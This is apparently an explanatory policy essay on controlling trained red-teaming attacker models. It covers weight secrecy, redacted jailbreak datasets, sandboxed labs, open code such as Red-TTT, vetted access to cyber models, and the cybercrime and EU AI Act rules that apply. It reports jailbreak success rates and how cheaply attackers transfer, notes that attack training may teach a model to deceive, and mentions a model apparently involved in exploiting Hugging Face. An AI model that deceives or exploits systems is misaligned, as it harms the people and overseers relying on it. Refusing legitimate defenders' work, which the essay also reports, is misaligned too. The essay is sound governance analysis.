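Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for deceiving other models, which might make it more likely to deceive people too. Or the model might learn to deceive only when it is instructed to attack. To find out, a developer could give the model ordinary tasks before and after attack training, with no mention of red teaming, and look for lies, sabotage or attempts to get around rules. The developer should also test a copy that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on a harmless task, to help separate the effect of learning to attack from the effect of more training.

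## Controls on trained attackers and what they cost

A developer can limit who holds an attacker model's weights, what its published transcripts contain, where it runs and who may send it requests. Each limit reduces some of the risk from theft, misuse by employees, copied attacks or dangerous replies, but also makes the model less useful to people with a good reason to use it.

### Private weights

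OpenAI describes GPT-Red as internal-only and keeps it separate from the models it sells. If a product had GPT-Red's skills, any customer who jailbroke it could probably use them, so the separation would matter even if nobody stole the weights. The separation does little to prevent misuse by employees who already have access. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many people can use GPT-Red or whether it records what they do with it.

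The main disadvantage of these controls is that other developers of AI systems benefit directly from GPT-Red only when OpenAI chooses to test their products, as it did with Vendy, the vending-machine agent made by Andon Labs. OpenAI disclosed the flaws it found in Vendy and said that new safeguards were being tested.

The Capital One researchers propose a looser rule in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026). They recommend that anyone who adapts their system share the resulting attacks only with verified safety researchers, and check a person's institutional affiliation before giving them trained weights. An affiliation check is easy, but it excludes independent researchers, and the owner learns little from it about what someone intends to do.

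It also protects only the small network that chooses what to combine, because everything else in the system is public. Training a replacement would cost between $140 and $240 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for Slingshot.

A stolen copy would still be useful against models it wasn't trained to attack. One version, trained against a Mistral model and then used on Llama 3 70B without further training, succeeded in 25.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for random combinations of the same material and 45.0% for a network trained against Llama itself. A thief could therefore get better results by spending a couple of hundred dollars on training against the target model.

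### Redacted transcripts

Before releasing its human jailbreaks, Scale AI removed all of the target models' replies and many of the conversations about biological, chemical and computer security. Its lawyers also helped check the dataset against US export rules for arms and for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Li and colleagues argue that the remaining data added little risk because large collections of manual jailbreaks were already circulating widely.

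Removing the replies addresses the risk that a transcript contains accurate instructions for something harmful. It does less to prevent copied attacks, since the human messages remain. Someone could also collect new replies by sending those messages to the three defended models that anyone can download.

Besides removing training pairs, redaction prevents anyone outside Scale from reading the original replies to check whether the successes were real, which matters because judges often make mistakes. The redactions also affect the subjects where a missed failure could do the most damage. An attacker trained to imitate the public transcripts will see many examples about, say, harassment or fraud, and few about pathogens. To test a model on pathogens, a developer has to pay for its own experts or rely on reinforcement learning to fill the gap.

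Li and colleagues took two other precautions that placed no burden on outsiders. They got permission to attack CYGNET, the one defended model that wasn't public, and before publishing they told the makers of all the defences what they had found.

### A closed laboratory

Tava never ran the attacker against a product in use or a model run by another company, and excluded working malicious code from the study. The computers could connect only to approved addresses, which included the dataset sites during preparation. A switch could stop the training scripts, but only at their next checkpoint. Tava keeps the attacks, replies and trained adapters private and did the analysis from numerical summaries.

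The connection limits make it harder for weights or attacks to leak by accident, and for an attacker model to reach a real system. The second risk is greater with newer attackers, which use tools and run programs, than with models that only write text. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new cybersecurity model had not been involved in exploiting the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The wording suggests that another OpenAI model had been. The company says it now runs its tests of exploit-writing in hardened, isolated environments, and monitors one of them strictly for misaligned behaviour.

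Tava's precautions also limit what the study can show. An attacker confined to small downloadable models provides no direct evidence about commercial agents. Readers can't look through the 600 attacks to check whether they really used the same trick, which is often the best test of variety. But Tava published the models, settings and random seeds, so another group with one suitable GPU could run a similar experiment and read its own attacks. This is a reasonable compromise for research on how training behaves, but it would be much less satisfactory for a claim that a product is safe, because outsiders couldn't recreate the product.

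### Published code

Other researchers release nearly everything. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that keeps learning while it attacks, and its code is public. Most trained attackers have fixed weights after training, but Red-TTT updates its weights slightly after each group of attempts at a goal. The updates emphasize the highest-scoring attack, because only one has to work. Red-TTT discards them before the next goal. It only needs to be able to send the target messages and read the replies.

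Hu and colleagues tried this with three attackers, all built on the same small Qwen model. One was the ordinary model with a prompt, one followed a published method for rewriting requests, and one was Jailbreak-R1, whose makers had released its trained weights. The table gives the share of HarmBench goals each achieved within 120 attempts, averaged over four targets that include DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

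| Attacker | Fixed weights | Updated during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with a prompt | 38% | 57% |
| Published rewriting method | 68% | 81% |
| Jailbreak-R1's released weights | 61% | 79% |

Without access to Jailbreak-R1's weights, an offender could have used the rewriting method and done slightly better than with them. The published code improved every attacker by 13 to 19 points. These results complicate the common advice to share code and withhold weights. Trained weights can save an offender effort, but code that adapts any attacker to any target may help more, at least when the offender can make 120 attempts.

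Legitimate testers get the same 13 to 19 points. Openness also let Hu and colleagues compare a rival's trained attacker with their own under the same conditions. When a developer reports results from a private attacker, nobody can find out whether a free method would have done as well.

Once code is public, the main control left is for the provider to ban accounts that send many attacks, but these bans also affect testers who mean no harm.

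### Vetted access to GPT-6 Cyber

A company can also keep a dangerous model on its own servers and let approved people use it there. OpenAI does this with models trained to find and exploit flaws in ordinary software, which raise a similar dual-use problem. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was shifting from limiting what its models can do to checking who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

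The latest of these models, GPT‑6 Cyber, came out on November 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few approved customers could use it at first, for fear that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. These customers include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026).

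Customers get the model through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with fewer safeguards. Daybreak Red adds the specialised models, for people whose authorised work includes developing exploits or red teaming. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors use, restricts it to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, so a stolen password alone shouldn't let an intruder in.

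The tier makes an enormous difference. OpenAI measured how often its models fulfilled advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, a defender in the lower tier is hardly better off than a member of the public. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models, so refusals also affect people OpenAI has no reason to distrust.

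O'Shei objects that vetting favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on get less help. OpenAI can answer that individuals may apply, and that it reports the flaws it finds. By August, GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could let an intruder gain extra privileges. Reporting them benefits people outside the programme, but it also leaves maintainers with hundreds of reports to deal with and no guarantee that they can use the tool that produced them.

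OpenAI could offer GPT-Red in the same way. Customers could use it without a copy of the weights, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. But attacks that a customer had already obtained would still be easy to copy. Three differences also make the precedent weaker than it looks.

A software tester can usually put a copy of the program in a sealed environment, as OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to do. But many AI agents run on a model that another company hosts, so testers have to send attacks over the internet and may need permission from both the agent's maker and the model's provider.

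Flaws in a model can also be harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. Google fixed a serious flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in the part of its Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model developer may have to retrain the model to stop a type of attack, and some versions of the attack may still work afterwards. A few weeks' head start therefore helps a model developer less than a browser maintainer.

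GPT-Red learned by attacking OpenAI's own models, so an approved customer could use it to list ways to break products that OpenAI sells. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to be stricter with GPT-Red than with a model that mostly finds flaws in other people's software. Concern about misuse could lead to the same policy, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two motives apart.

### What three laws cover

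Unlike private rules, which apply only to people who accept them, criminal law covers everyone. But the two cybercrime laws most likely to matter are much older than attacker models, and the EU's AI Act deals mainly with the models being tested, so how each law applies to an attacker model has to be inferred from its wording.

The Budapest Convention is a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 requires countries to make it a crime to intentionally and without right make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access to a computer, illegal interception of data, or interference with data or systems. The article excludes tools that aren't meant for committing an offence, such as those used for authorised testing. Countries may opt out of most of the article.

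A model trained to steal data from strangers' email agents would plausibly fall under Article 6. GPT-Red and Tava's attacker almost certainly don't, because their makers built them for authorised tests. A trained attacker that a researcher publishes for testing probably falls outside it too, even if some people download it for other reasons. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the word "primarily" will usually exclude dual-use devices. But if a criminal fine-tuned a published attacker for theft, the new version might well count as "adapted" for an offence.

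Whether Article 6 applies also depends on the kind of attack. A prompt injection that makes an agent forward private emails or delete files looks like illegal access or data interference, but a jailbreak often doesn't. For example, a pupil who tricks an AI homework tutor into giving an answer is using an account the school provided and gets nobody else's data. That may break the provider's terms without being a computer crime. An attacker model that writes only jailbreaks could therefore fall largely outside Article 6, even if it draws out instructions for a weapon. Other laws may cover what someone does with those instructions.

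Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 probably goes further. The section makes it an offence to make or supply an article intending it to be used for hacking, to obtain one for that purpose, or to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so a file of weights would plausibly qualify. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

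The offence based on belief is the difficult one for researchers. A supplier can commit it without wanting anyone to commit a crime, and the section has no written exception for testing tools. Knowing that one in a thousand downloaders might misuse an attacker model is probably not the same as believing that misuse is likely. Under their guidance, prosecutors should also consider whether people widely use the article for legitimate purposes. Even so, if a researcher wrote that criminals would probably use a model and then put its weights online, that statement might be the prosecution's best evidence. This could discourage people from writing frankly about the risks of what they publish.

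Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to evaluate the models with methods that reflect the state of the art. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to be in this category. The Act doesn't require a trained attacker, but if trained attackers become standard, a regulator could reasonably argue that a test without one is out of date.

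Article 55 also requires providers to protect these models against theft and other security threats, but it is doubtful that this covers an internal attacker. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, which probably passes the 10²⁵ threshold, so GPT-Red could plausibly fall into the category too if OpenAI offered it in Europe. While it stays inside the company, the Act's exclusions for research and purely internal processes may apply, though one could argue that they don't because OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train products it sells. If the exclusions apply, the Act requires OpenAI to protect the models that GPT-Red attacks but not GPT-Red itself, although stolen weights from either would be dangerous.

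### Checking results from a private attacker

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat a test that uses GPT-Red. The attackers also change over time. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with what it calls its latest internal red-teaming attackers, so a reader who sees a lower failure rate than last year's has to trust OpenAI to have made the newer test at least as hard.

Developers who release their models' weights have a related complaint. The EU's testing duties apply to the largest open models as well as to closed ones, but these developers may have nothing as strong as GPT-Red to test with. They also need good tests more than most, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Some of them compete with OpenAI, so OpenAI is unlikely to give them its attacker.

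One answer is testing as a service. A developer would submit a model before release, and the attacker's owner would run the attacker against it and return the successful attacks, without sharing the attacker's weights. An independent company would be a better host than a competitor, which could learn a lot from a rival's unreleased model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a partial precedent, in which an outside company worked with OpenAI to measure the model's hacking ability. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one test, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That work tested Astra's ability to attack other systems, though, while the proposed service would have to test how well a model resists attack. The service would also have to be free or cheap for small developers, or it would repeat the problem O’Shei describes.

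Government institutes could check claims on the public's behalf. The British and American institutes have some experience from helping to run the 2025 prompt-injection contest. They could send requests to GPT-Red on OpenAI's servers, which avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen, and publish the attacks' success rate without the attacks themselves. For models covered by Article 55, the EU can also demand documents about adversarial testing and evaluate the models itself. These powers help regulators more than customers, who might be told only that a model satisfied an official.

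However, access to GPT-Red would be less useful to outside testers than it seems. An institute that reran OpenAI's test could confirm that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but not that it resists other attackers. The institute would learn more by training its own attacker against the finished model. It would need computing power, many queries and permission to send attacks, but not access to GPT-Red. Keeping an attacker secret does less harm if outsiders can freely attack the target model.

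A company could also delay release, publishing an attacker's weights only once the models it trained against are no longer in use. Open developers would get a tool that was a year or two old, which might still find weaknesses in their models. It is hard to decide when the danger has passed, because GPT-Red could break nearly all of the models it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, and businesses often keep old models in their products longer than the developer would like. The company could publish some of the attacks and watch what happens before releasing the weights.

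Legal protection for people who test in good faith may be the easiest improvement to make. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main US hacking law. The UK's Computer Misuse Act has long lacked a defence for such research, and security researchers have campaigned for one. Protection from prosecution doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account. Many companies that pay outsiders to report software flaws already promise not to sue those who follow their rules. An AI developer could make the same promise for attacks on its models and add that it won't ban registered testers for sending them.

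Such a promise would also need to cover how the model treats the tester. OpenAI has trained Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. That is a sensible defence against criminals, but a tester who sends hundreds of attacks could be flagged too, and so test a stricter model than ordinary customers use and overstate how safe the ordinary model is. Registered testers would need accounts that the model treats the same as ordinary customers' accounts.

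Registration reduces the risk that criminals will claim to be testers. The protection could also be conditional on attacking only the tester's own accounts and data, reporting serious flaws privately and waiting a fixed time before publishing. Someone who stole a stranger's emails would break those conditions even if they claimed to be a tester. Good faith is harder to judge with jailbreaks, because a successful test can leave the tester with dangerous instructions. A developer could ask testers to delete such replies after reporting them, but it could not make sure they did.
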